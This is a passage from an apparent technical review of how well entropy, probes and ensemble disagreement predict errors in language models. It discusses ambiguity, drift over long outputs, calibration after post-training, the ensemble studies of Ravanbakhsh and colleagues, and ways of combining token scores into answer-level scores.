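The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on labels made in the same way as the test labels. Those labels are noisy: a human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 items, and in passages with planted errors Claude missed 19% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. A probe can learn to reproduce consistent mistakes in the labels, an advantage entropy lacks because it isn't trained on them. But the gap is wide enough that this advantage probably doesn't explain all of it. The network evidently contains information about errors that the entropy of its output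 leaves out.

Multiple-choice questions remove most of the harmless reasons for high entropy, because the model can only answer with one of a few letters. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) computed entropy over the four answer letters for about 7,000 questions from MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B answered 62% correctly, and entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an AUROC of 0.805, which is better than on long answers but far from perfect.

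### False alarms when several answers are right

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measures how much harmless variety in correct answers distorts uncertainty scores, using 539 sets of three closely matched questions. In each set, one question has a single correct answer. Another accepts any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out a detail the reader needs, so the proper response is to ask for clarification. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and people checked every one, editing or rejecting those that fell short.

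One study tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1. Its main measure was the prediction rejection ratio, which is how quickly the remaining answers improve as the most uncertain ones are discarded. The ratio is 0 if answers are discarded in random order and 1 if the order is perfect. The average token entropy of an answer had a ratio of 0.593 on questions with one correct answer and 0.405 on questions with several.

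We would expect this drop from the example of British cities and unknown birthdays, since a model that divides its probability among several good answers looks as uncertain as one that is guessing. All 16 scores had a lower ratio on average in this setting, including those that compare the meanings of several answers. However, seven of the scores improved slightly for Qwen-2.5-14B, and four did for Llama-3.1-8B.

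Questions with a missing detail caused the opposite problem. The models almost never asked for clarification, but chose one interpretation and answered with less uncertainty than they showed on ordinary wrong answers. When the researchers mixed these questions with the single-answer ones and counted any direct answer to them as an error, the ratio for average token entropy was 0.445. A question with many good answers raises entropy without any error, but an unclear question may leave it low while the model answers something the user did not ask. The common claim that ambiguity raises entropy is therefore only partly right.

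One remedy is to estimate ambiguity separately. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that adding a signal of whether a question is ambiguous improved error prediction for every model, dataset and uncertainty measure it tested. Its method needs training questions with ambiguity labels, which many fields lack. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues against estimating ambiguity from a model's answers, because the answers also vary when the model lacks knowledge. Its method instead lists plausible interpretations of the question and measures the uncertainty among them, without generating answers. Both methods work on whole questions, so neither can determine whether entropy at a particular token is harmless.

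### Separating the knowable from the unknowable

In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) tried to separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from other uncertainty at each token. They contrast "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has one natural continuation, with "Vänern is", which has many, so only uncertainty about the first is epistemic.

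Nobody knows the true distribution of the next token in ordinary text, so the researchers used a larger model as a stand-in. They took Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended and selected tokens for which the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits (1.4 to 2.1 nats). They labeled the uncertainty knowable if the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA was almost certain at the same position, and inherent in the text if its entropy was also 2 to 3 bits. They then trained a linear probe to predict this label from the smaller model's internal values alone.

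The probe had an AUROC of 0.94, while the best entropy threshold scored 0.54. Entropy scored low partly because the researchers chose narrow entropy bands to remove the strong correlation between the two models' entropies across all tokens. The result shows that among tokens with nearly the same entropy, the network holds a great deal of information about which kind of uncertainty is present. It does not show that entropy is useless.

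The probe also worked on material unlike its training text, with AUROCs of 0.82 on computer code, 0.79 on proceedings of the European Parliament and 0.88 on question-and-answer forums. These tests leave out the difficult cases, in which the large model is moderately certain. When the researchers included them in a test against the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, the probe's accuracy fell from about 85% to 75%. Unlike real text, the test sets also contain equal numbers of both kinds of token.

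A more basic limitation is that the label depends on the large model's predictions, not on the truth. When the large model also lacks the relevant knowledge, the method wrongly attributes the uncertainty to the text. The reference model of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues has the same limitation.

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a test that needs no larger model once it is set up. They took one of the small model's likely next tokens, appended it to the text, added an end-of-document marker, and repeated the original text. If the model lacks the relevant fact, it should repeat the token. If many continuations are natural, one example should change its prediction little. They did this for several candidate tokens and used the lowest resulting entropy as the score.

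With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this score had an AUROC of 0.71 against labels from the 30-billion-parameter version, compared with 0.56 for ordinary entropy. Without the end-of-document marker, the score's AUROC fell to 0.56. On Pythia, another family of models, the score was barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.54. Because these results depend so heavily on the model and on one marker, the trained probe is the stronger evidence.

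The probes for false entities can be seen as a successor to this work. They are trained on labels from web searches instead of a larger model's confidence, so they learn to detect errors directly, but someone has to produce the labels.

### Errors at low entropy

A model can also be wrong without a rise in entropy. Patel and colleagues asked whether the same internal activity underlies uncertainty and error. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a layer's activity as a combination of a few "features" out of tens of thousands. Many of these features respond to a recognisable concept.

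Researchers sorted multiple-choice questions by whether the model was right and whether its entropy was in the lowest quarter (confident) or the highest (uncertain). They compared uncertain correct answers with confident correct ones to find features associated with uncertainty, and confident wrong answers with confident correct ones to find features associated with error. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found 700 features related only to uncertainty, 255 related only to error and 102 related to both.

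From the 102 mixed features, the researchers selected 55 that each lowered entropy without reducing accuracy when switched off. Switching off all 55 together cut mean entropy from 0.82 to 0.21 nats and raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0%. They also switched off a group of 86 features, selected only because switching off each one lowered entropy. Entropy fell by almost the same amount, but accuracy dropped by 10.8 percentage points. Lowering a model's entropy therefore does not necessarily make it more reliable.

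The evidence that uncertainty and error have separate features is weaker. When the researchers split the questions at the median entropy instead of using only the extremes, just 7.5% of Llama's error-only features kept that classification, and most of the others became mixed. They also tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Switching off error-only features one at a time hardly affected the answers.

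These features didn't predict errors better than entropy either. A classifier based on the error-only features was close to guessing. One based on three mixed features had an AUROC of 0.787, slightly below plain entropy's 0.805. A small study in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) suggests that looking at single features may be the wrong approach. In GPT-2 small, no single feature explained more than 6% of the variation in correctness, while a linear probe that combined the network's internal values explained over 35%.

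If the network has information about its errors, training might bring it out. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics. Before training, the confidence the models stated in words had a correlation of 0.04 with this probability. After training, the correlation was 0.73.

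The researchers then compared the trained confidence with what they call output consistency:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

where H is the entropy over the M options. This is entropy turned upside down and scaled to run from 0 to 1. On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency but only 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. Models trained on arithmetic also switched to following consistency when the researchers tested them on science or medicine.

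Thus, although the training rewarded only accurate predictions of correctness, the model's predictions on new subjects mostly restated its entropy. The consequences were worst on medical questions to which the model reliably gave the same wrong answer, where a warning is most needed. It greatly overestimated its chance of being right on these questions. Its predictions never fell below the 25% expected from guessing, although its accuracy on many of them was close to zero. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may hold a false belief in the same way as a true one, with no internal sign of the error.

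The probes for false entities give some reason to doubt that this limit is absolute, since they far outperformed entropy on medical answers that were not in their training data. However, those probes are applied to an answer as the model writes it, and they worked almost as well on text written by other models, with AUROCs typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower. They may therefore detect the kinds of name or citation that tend to be invented, which is impossible before the model has produced an answer. Yax and colleagues also studied only fairly small models that answered without writing out their reasoning.

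### Drift as the text grows

An entropy threshold that works at the start of an answer may not work at the end. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* compares the average entropy of models' own text with their average surprise at human text. The two should match at every step if the models are well calibrated. The paper tests base models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters on continuations of up to 1,024 tokens. Surprise at human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text grew, but the entropy of the models' own text started close to it and then kept rising. Mark Braverman and colleagues found the same rise in earlier models in 2020.

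Errors accumulate as a model writes. During training, a model continues text written by people, but in use it continues its own. Once it draws an odd token, the next prediction starts from unfamiliar text and is more spread out, which makes another odd token more likely. High entropy late in a long answer can therefore result from an earlier mistake and be only weak evidence that the current token is wrong.

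Larger models barely improve on this for prose. In a simplified version of the problem, a model goes astray whenever it produces a token that it saw only once in training. The chance of this shrinks with the amount of training data m in proportion to

m^(1/α − 1)

where α measures how quickly token frequencies fall from common to rare. For prose, α is about 1, so the exponent is near zero and more data hardly helps. For code it is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33. The measurements roughly agree. In the newer model families, the gap between entropy and surprise shrank with model size with an exponent of about −0.13 for prose and −0.35 for code. A model ten times larger would thus have a gap 26% smaller in prose and 55% smaller in code.

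Tests of entropy on human-written text, such as the reference solutions that He and colleagues used, do not show this drift. A threshold chosen on such text may raise too many alarms late in a long generated text, so it is safer to choose one on the model's own output and to check early and late positions separately.

### What post-training changes

Most people use models that have gone through post-training, which often makes token probabilities less well calibrated. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning caused most of the loss of calibration. Three further rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce responses that people prefer, did not make calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises later evidence that both kinds of training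 degrade the good calibration of base models. One mechanism it points to is that the reward models used to score responses during reinforcement learning often give confident responses higher scores, whether or not they are correct.

Post-training also lowers entropy, which counteracts the drift. In the comparison of entropy with surprise at human text, instruction tuning reduced entropy but increased surprise, and the largest models went from too much entropy to too little. Lowering the temperature had the same two effects. The lower entropy here reflects less variety rather than greater knowledge.

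Reinforcement learning can concentrate a model's predictions even where there is no single right answer. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) compares a model after ordinary fine-tuning with the same model after reinforcement learning. When asked to describe two children playing with a ball on a beach, the model put more of its probability on a few opening tokens after reinforcement learning, and its first-token entropy was generally lower across prompts. Many openings would suit such a description, so the lower entropy does not indicate a lower risk of error.

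A threshold chosen for a base model therefore needs replacing after post-training, though the ranking of positions by entropy may change less. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model is rewarded when a program confirms its final answer. After 1,360 training steps, more than 86% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were also in the top fifth for the base model. If the two rankings were unrelated, the overlap would be about 20%. The positions with the highest entropy at the start also tended to gain the most entropy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) warns that average entropy hides very uneven changes, and cites research that traced most of the fall in entropy to a small share of token updates.

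Stable ranks alone do not show that entropy still predicts errors, because training also changes which errors a model makes. But both Llama models in the trivia test were instruction-tuned, and entropy still predicted their errors with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.84. At least on short factual questions, entropy can separate errors from correct answers well even when a model is poorly calibrated after post-training.

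The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on what it rewards. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses the gap in probability between competing tokens as the reward, and reports better calibration on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions with no loss of accuracy. Rewarding confidence could easily make a model overconfident. It can help if the model's answers with larger gaps are more often correct, but this assumption fails for confident errors.

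Developers can also try to calibrate a post-trained model by adjusting it until its confidence matches the base model's on unlabelled questions. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) finds that this makes the post-trained model underconfident, because the two models sometimes prefer different answers. For example, if the base model gives 0.55 to a wrong answer and post-training teaches the model the right one, copying the 0.55 makes the right answer look much less reliable than it is. This happens even when the base model is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence refers to a different answer.

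## What variance across samples adds to entropy

Comparing weight samples takes extra passes over the text and, in its best form, several separately trained models. There is little evidence that per-class variance justifies this extra computation, partly because most researchers who compare weight samples summarise them with other measures.

### Which studies measure variance

Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022) ran the most direct test in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*. They computed the variance of each class's probability across weight samples, averaged it over the classes and compared the result with entropy and disagreement. Their models assigned labels to text rather than predicting next tokens. Zhang and colleagues study modern language models but measure disagreement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mainly measure spread, their name for the average divergence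 of the geometric pool from its members.

These measures tend to rise and fall together, but they weight improbable tokens differently. A good result for disagreement or spread therefore suggests that variance may also work well, but doesn't show that it does.

| Study | Signal | Weight samples | What the signal should predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulmer and colleagues | Per-class variance and disagreement | Dropout passes, sampled weights, separate networks | Loss on labels, and whether a text is of an unfamiliar kind |
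| Zhang and colleagues | Disagreement | Two copies with noise in the attention weights | Whether a whole solution is wrong |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Spread | Separately trained models, usually two or three | Divergence from a larger model |

None of the three checks variance against labelled errors at single tokens of a large language model, and related work does little to help. Grünefeld and colleagues compute their squared gradient for a whole answer rather than a single token, and Huang's Gaussian-mixture samples hardly differed from one another in two tiny language models. Bayesian adapters have a longer record on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is one token. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers, including Balabanov and Linander (2024), have mostly judged these adapters by whether confidence matches accuracy. That tests the averaged prediction, which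 can be well calibrated whether or not the variance around it is useful.

### Class variance in small classifiers

Ulmer and colleagues compared eight kinds of model. Some were LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, which they trained from scratch. The others were versions of BERT, a transformer already trained on a large body of text, which they only had to fine-tune. The models sorted English voice commands by purpose, found names in Danish news and identified parts of speech in Finnish. The researchers also had unfamiliar text in each language, such as tweets in Danish and hospital records and poetry in Finnish.

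A useful signal should be higher on the unfamiliar text, and it should rank tokens by the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct label less probability. The researchers measured the ranking with Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of tokens and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. No signal was best across all the settings, and different signals from the same model often performed about equally well. At single tokens, only some models showed a positive relation between uncertainty and loss. Those results came from signals such as the highest probability or the gap between the top two, which need only one output distribution. Variance therefore offered no consistent advantage over signals from an ordinary pass for finding wrong labels.

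Example sentences suggest why. The samples disagreed little throughout, so nearly all of the predictive entropy came from the average entropy of the individual samples. Ulmer and colleagues read this as a sign that most of the uncertainty was aleatoric, but the samples could equally have shared the same gaps in what they had learned.

More training data improved the pre-trained models at their tasks, but on unfamiliar text it made their uncertainty a poorer guide to their loss. This is odd, because more data ought to reduce ignorance. The researchers speculate that fine-tuning gradually makes a model forget features that would otherwise have raised its uncertainty.

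Variance has worked better with images. Smith and Gal found that disagreement rose on images far from anything realistic but not on blends of real images, and that variance followed similar trends. A measure of missing knowledge should behave this way. However, even an unfamiliar sentence consists of familiar tokens, so text may have no equivalent of an image that looks like nothing in the training data.

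### Disagreement and wrong solutions in mathematics

Zhang and colleagues provide the fullest comparison on current types of language model. For every token of a solution, they use two noisy copies of the model to compute the predictive entropy, the mean sample entropy and the disagreement. They then sum each quantity over the whole solution and test how well the total separates wrong solutions from right ones.

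On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the three totals had AUROCs of 0.806, 0.806 and 0.797 for Llama-3.2-1B, and 0.825, 0.824 and 0.829 for Llama-3.1-8B. A baseline that the paper calls predictive entropy reached only 0.571 and 0.580. This gap may not be due to the weight samples alone. The baseline uses a single ordinary pass, but it also averages the entropy over the tokens of a solution, whereas the new scores add it up.

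An appendix separates these two changes. The table gives AUROCs for the 1B model on MATH500, GSM8K (school problems) and DeepScaleR (very hard problems).

| Score | MATH500, mean | MATH500, sum | GSM8K, mean | GSM8K, sum | DeepScaleR, mean | DeepScaleR, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log probability, one pass | 0.554 | 0.794 | 0.690 | 0.737 | 0.538 | 0.826 |
| Single-pass entropy | 0.571 | – | 0.712 | – | 0.561 | – |
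| Predictive entropy | 0.571 | 0.806 | 0.709 | 0.751 | 0.562 | 0.836 |
| Mean sample entropy | 0.570 | 0.806 | 0.709 | 0.750 | 0.560 | 0.835 |
| Disagreement | 0.616 | 0.797 | 0.660 | 0.718 | 0.621 | 0.829 |
| Number of tokens alone | – | 0.763 | – | 0.657 | – | 0.787 |

Predictive entropy averaged over tokens scores the same whether it comes from the noisy copies or from one ordinary pass. Almost all of the gain on MATH500 comes from summing over tokens instead of averaging. A sum grows with the length of the solution, and length alone has an AUROC of 0.763 there, presumably because the model writes long solutions to hard problems and often gets them wrong. Any positive quantity that stays roughly constant from token to token would do about as well as length when summed.

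Summed single-pass entropy would have been the fairest baseline, but the table has no entry for it. Mean sample entropy is a close substitute because it doesn't compare the samples, and it does as well as predictive entropy everywhere in the table. Even the summed log probability of the chosen tokens, which needs no noisy copies, comes within 0.015 of predictive entropy on all three sets. For the 8B model on MATH500, it reached 0.814, against 0.829 for disagreement.

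Gaps of this size are hard to distinguish from chance. The 1B model solved only about 128 of the 500 problems, so an AUROC near 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.02. Comparing two scores on the same problems reduces the error in their difference, but the paper's error margins cover only variation between random seeds, not the choice of problems.

Predictive entropy and mean sample entropy are close because they differ only by disagreement, which is small. Adding it to mean sample entropy therefore barely changes the ranking of solutions, but disagreement might still rank them well by itself. The averaged scores are the best test of this because length does not inflate them. On the two harder sets, average disagreement beats average predictive entropy by 0.045 and 0.059, but on GSM8K it loses by 0.049. Disagreement seems to contain some information of its own on difficult problems, although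 an AUROC of 0.62 is weak for a warning.

The same comparison was less favourable to disagreement when Zhang and colleagues tested two Llama and two Qwen models on all three sets. Summed disagreement beat summed predictive entropy in only one of the twelve combinations of model and set, by 0.004 for the 8B Llama on MATH500. For both Qwen models, mean sample entropy was the best of the three scores on every set, and disagreement trailed it by 0.03 to 0.08. On GSM8K, DeepConf, which averages the log-probabilities of the leading candidates from one ordinary pass, beat all three scores for every model except the smaller Qwen.

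Too much noise made all three scores worse, including the two entropies. A user with a different model would have to search for a suitable noise scale before expecting even these results.

### Other tasks and single tokens

Zhang and colleagues found that disagreement selected less accurate answers than picking at random would have. They ranked the answers of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by each score and kept the more certain half. They then measured precision, the share of claims that are true, using FActScore, which breaks long answers into small claims and checks each one, here with GPT-5-mini as the judge. Precision was 52% before selection. It rose to 60% with predictive entropy and 62% with mean sample entropy, but fell to 45% with disagreement. Disagreement should have worked better on facts than on arithmetic, because factual errors come from missing knowledge.

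Length may have influenced this result too, because these scores are sums. The result is still the reverse of what the theory predicts, and it fits the objection that fixed-size noise measures a prediction's sensitivity, regardless of what the model knows. On each of three kinds of logic puzzle, the three scores had AUROCs within 0.04 of one another, and the AUROCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.72 across the puzzles. On programming problems, disagreement had an AUROC of 0.606 and predictive entropy had one of 0.632.

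Disagreement looks better for choosing among several solutions to the same problem. The problem's difficulty is then the same for every candidate, and Zhang and colleagues also divided the scores by length. They had the models write 16 solutions to each MATH500 problem and used the scores in a vote on the final answer. The 1B model got 28.3% of the problems right with disagreement, 27.1% with predictive entropy, and 26.4% with the solutions' log probability. For the 8B model, the figures were 52.4%, 51.3%, and 50.9%. The improvement over predictive entropy, about one percentage point, is similar to the variation between repeated runs. With 256 solutions per GSM8K problem, disagreement was slightly worse than predictive entropy for the 1B model.

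Another experiment tested how difficulty affects the signals. The researchers sorted 5,500 mathematics problems into eleven levels by how often a Qwen model failed them in ten attempts, then had the 1B Llama try to solve them. Wrong solutions had higher average scores than right ones at every level, so the scores don't just measure difficulty. But their AUROCs tended to fall as the problems got harder, particularly at levels seven to nine, where users would most need a warning.

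There are only four worked examples for single tokens. In one, the model wrote 7200 − 9600 instead of 9600 − 7200, and both mean sample entropy and disagreement jumped at the reversal. In another, it left out the seven-year age difference between two people, and uncertainty was high where it wrote "45" instead of "52". These examples are encouraging for locating errors, but they give no reason to compute disagreement as well, since entropy rose at the same places.

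This study may also understate how useful weight samples can be. Each estimate compares only two slightly perturbed copies of the same model. Comparing separately trained models is a much stronger test.

### Visible and invisible error

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues examined 72 groups of public models and a family of small models they trained themselves. In many groups, the models differ only in their random seed, which determines the random choices made at the start of training and the order of the data. Other groups pair models of similar size from successive generations, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The test text came from web pages collected in August 2026, to limit overlap with the training data.

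They divide a typical member's avoidable error into a part that the ensemble can reveal and a part that it cannot:

L̄ − E = (L̄ − L_pool) + (L_pool − E)

L̄ is the average loss of the members, L_pool is the loss of their pooled prediction, and E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. The first bracket is the spread, which is zero when the members agree. The paper calls it visible because anyone can compute it without knowing the correct tokens. The second bracket is the invisible error, which includes every mistake the members share.

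Three of the largest Delphi models, with 9.7 billion parameters each, had an average loss of 0.446 nats per byte, and their pool had a loss of 0.435. The gap between these losses, corrected for having only three members, gives a spread of 0.0162. If the unavoidable loss E is 0.334, the avoidable error is 0.1125, and the spread accounts for 14% of it. Even a perfect measurement of the spread would leave the other 86% undetected.

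E is the weak point in this calculation because nobody knows how predictable text is. The value 0.334 is the lowest loss any tested model achieved, so the true value should not be higher. The researchers consider values down to 0.260 plausible, and at 0.260 the visible share is only 9%. The split also treats avoidable loss as missing knowledge, which is correct only for calibrated models. The 23 Pythia and Qwen base models the researchers checked had an expected calibration error of 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points for the top token, so the assumption is reasonable before post-training.

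### The collapse of disagreement in large models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues find that spread falls as models grow, roughly as N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ is between about 0.08 and 0.20 depending on the model family. A tenfold increase in size therefore reduces spread by 17% to 37%. Disagreement in the usual sense follows nearly the same trend, with exponents of 0.12 to 0.19 in the public families.

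As models grew, disagreement shrank quickly at tokens with low entropy under a fixed model and slowly at tokens with high entropy. The remaining disagreement is therefore increasingly concentrated where entropy is already high, which makes variance less likely to catch confident errors.

Spread depends much less on other factors. It hardly changed beyond a moderate amount of training data, and changed only slightly beyond a moderate length of preceding text. The type of text mattered more: spread was up to several times higher on chess games, folk tunes, chemical formulas and formal proofs than on ordinary web text. A threshold chosen on one kind of text would therefore raise a very different number of alarms on another.

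Andreas Kirsch had already described the collapse in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2025). He suggested that one large network may behave like an average of many smaller ones. Averaging reduces variance, so the mean of ten independent predictions has a tenth of the variance of one. Two large networks could then agree closely because each has already averaged away its internal differences, rather than because they know more.

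Ravanbakhsh and colleagues reply that less disagreement does not in itself make ensembles less informative, because the total error also shrinks. In their fits, the invisible error falls with exponents of 0.17 to 0.33, faster than the spread in every family. The largest Delphi model is 22 times the size of the smallest and has nearly half the spread. With E at 0.334, its avoidable error is two thirds lower, so the visible share rises from 9% to 14%.

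This reply is plausible, but the size of the effect depends heavily on E, which has to be guessed. If E is 0.260, the visible share rises only from 7.6% to 8.7%. If E were zero, which is not realistic for human text, the share would fall. Even in the optimistic extrapolation, the central estimates of the visible share at a trillion parameters run from 13% to 33%, so most of the error remains invisible in every family.

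The findings of Kirsch and of Ravanbakhsh's group can both be right, since one describes the absolute amount of disagreement and the other describes how much of the error comes from disagreement. For a warning system, the absolute amount determines where to put the threshold. A variance threshold chosen on a small model will flag fewer tokens on a larger one, and some of the tokens it misses will be errors.

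### Predicting the distance from a stronger model

The visible share is an average over a whole text, but a warning also has to be high at the positions where the predictions are poor. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how far the members' predictions were from those of a stronger reference model at 1,280 positions in 40 passages. They then predicted this divergence separately from the spread, from the single-pass entropy of one member, and from a linear probe on the network's internal values. The table gives R² for the largest models in each family. An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse than that.

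| Models | Spread | Single-pass entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.351 | 0.265 | 0.100 |
| DataDecide | 0.273 | 0.127 | −0.083 |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | 0.536 | 0.096 | −1.349 |
| Delphi | 0.347 | 0.116 | −1.591 |

This is the strongest evidence that comparing models adds information beyond entropy. An R² of 0.536 implies a correlation of at least 0.73 between spread and divergence. Entropy probably does poorly because it is also high at harmless positions, as in the request to name a British city. The divergence can be small there, and so can the spread if the members agree.

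The advantage appears only in larger models. Entropy was the better predictor at every size of character-level model tested; these models predict one byte at a time and have at most about 50 million parameters. The best result, for Qwen, came from pairs of models from different generations. Those models differ in their training data and methods as well as their seeds, so the result is weak evidence about what two noisy copies of one model could achieve.

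The test also has a feature that favours spread. The target is the members' average divergence from the reference, and this average splits exactly in the same way as the loss:

mean over m of KL(p_ref ‖ q_m) = KL(p_ref ‖ pool) + spread

The quantity to be predicted thus includes spread itself, so spread would correlate with the sum even if it had no relation to the pool's own error. The visible share is small on average, so this overlap probably does not explain the whole result. A stricter test would use spread to predict only the first term on the right, the error that remains after pooling.

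Divergence from a reference is not the same as error, because it misses misconceptions that all the models share and penalizes the smaller models wherever they are better than the reference. R² measures how well a straight line predicts a number, so we can't use it to work out how many wrong tokens a threshold would catch.

The probes did poorly, although Ahdritz and colleagues had succeeded with a similar one. Their probe only had to sort clear cases into two groups, while the probes here had to predict a number and were trained on just 1,152 positions. The poor results are therefore better evidence of how much data a probe needs than of what a network's internal values contain.

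### How related samples lose their differences

Few users have several separately trained versions of a model, so it matters whether cheaper samples preserve the differences between them. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied this with their character-level models by letting two models share the first part of their training and then continue on the same data in different orders. If they share a fraction f of the training, the share of the spread that disappears is about

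0.857 × f^0.445

Models that separate halfway through training have about 63% less spread than independent models. By the same formula, models that separate with a tenth of the training left have about 82% less. Most of the differences therefore arise early, and later training on its own recreates only part of them.

The researchers froze models after 62.5% of the training and trained pairs of LoRA adapters on the remaining data. These pairs had a quarter to half the spread of pairs of fully trained continuations from the same point, and 9% to 18% of the spread of independent models. Spread is roughly proportional to the square of the differences in probability, so those differences were about 30% to 40% as large as between independent models. Adapters of higher rank made better predictions but did not consistently disagree more.

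The adapters agreed more closely with one another, but their pooled prediction had a higher loss than a single model with all its weights trained further. A user who took low variance among the adapters as a sign of reliability would have been misled.

Forcing the samples apart does not solve the problem. In a further experiment, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded one model during training for disagreeing with the other, much as Riaz and colleagues penalise similarity between their adapters. The spread rose to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its previous value. But the members' own predictions became worse, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the added spread, so the pool gained almost nothing. Most of the new disagreement came from new mistakes, not from previously hidden gaps in knowledge.

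These experiments used models with at most 170 million parameters and only one pair per setting, so the exact percentages may not apply to a large language model, but the direction of the result probably does. Adapters on a finished model share its entire pretraining, and noise or dropout involves no separate training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cite a more favourable result for classification, a 2026 study by Mühlematter and colleagues that reports good diversity and calibration for groups of adapters. That study compared the adapter groups with networks fine-tuned from one shared base, an easier standard to meet than independent pretraining.

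If the spread shrinks equally at every position, the ranking of positions stays the same, so a smaller spread can warn of errors just as well. The warning gets worse when the spread shrinks unevenly and disappears at the errors that all the samples share because of their common training. The branching experiments measure how much spread remains in total. Whether the remaining spread still identifies the erroneous tokens is an open question, and the most important one for the methods that use less compute.

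### One larger model for the same cost

The resources used for several models could instead go to a single better one, which would make fewer errors to warn about. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared the two options and found that the larger model had the lower loss in most cases, although the gap generally narrowed as models grew.

In one example, a pool of two models with 371 million parameters each had a loss of 0.5594 nats per byte, better than the 0.5650 of a 759-million-parameter model trained on the same amount of data. But a 598-million-parameter model trained on more data, using the same total compute as the pair, also reached 0.5594. The researchers' formulas predict that pairs will outperform single models trained with the same compute once each member has somewhere between 20 and 750 billion parameters, but that range is too wide to help much in planning.

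On the specialised texts, such as chess games and formal proofs, many ensembles beat a single model that uses the same amount of compute. The members disagree more on these texts, so pooling their predictions corrects more errors. The variance across members can be computed from the same passes, which the better predictions already justify.

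## Combining token scores into a warning about an answer

Entropy, variance and disagreement describe single token positions, but users usually want to know whether a whole answer is right. Scoring a whole answer requires choosing which tokens to include and how to combine their scores. Either choice can change which of two answers looks riskier.

### Mean, sum and maximum

Suppose answer A has four tokens, each with an entropy of 0.4 nats. Answer B has twenty tokens, nineteen at 0.1 nats and one, the start of a name, at 1.5.

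| Answer | Mean | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.17 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| A with a harmless opening of 16 tokens at 0.15 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.4 |

A is riskier than B by the mean, but less risky by the sum or the maximum. The third row gives the same answer as the first in more words, which raises its sum from less than half of B's to more than B's. A model can therefore lower the sum by leaving out explanation, without its answer being any more likely to be correct. Extra words can also lower the mean, which the harmless opening halved.

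The mean also hides the uncertain name in B among nineteen easy tokens. *Language Model Cascades* (2024), which studies when a small model should pass a question to a larger one, makes this objection to both sums and averages. The maximum reflects the name's uncertainty, but it also grows with length. If each token has a 1% chance of exceeding 2 nats for harmless reasons, 63% of 100-token answers contain such a token, and so do almost all 1,000-token answers. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) uses a compromise, the average probability of the least probable 10% of tokens.

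Researchers who combine probabilities instead of entropies usually take the arithmetic mean or the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n probabilities. Ten tokens at 0.9 have the same arithmetic mean, 0.90, as nine tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.1. The geometric mean is 0.90 for the first group but 0.79 for the second, because a single low probability reduces it more. Neither mean is the probability that the answer is correct, although both are easily mistaken for it because they lie between 0 and 1.

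An answer's mean entropy also depends on the kind of text it contains. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured how sharp the predictions of five reasoning models were for different kinds of token. All five made sharper predictions for digits, mathematical symbols and formatting than for words, and for the later pieces of a word than for its first piece. A solution full of equations can therefore have a lower mean entropy than one in prose, regardless of which is correct. Leaving the later pieces of words out of the score did not reliably improve the ranking of answers.

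### The length effect

In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured how uncertainty scores varied with the length of Llama-3.1-8B's translations, news summaries and GSM8K solutions. The score based on the probability of the entire output rose with length. Mean token entropy fell, even though averaging is supposed to remove the influence of length.

Their remedy is to fit a straight line to the scores as a function of length and keep only what the line does not explain:

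u′ = u − (αn + β)

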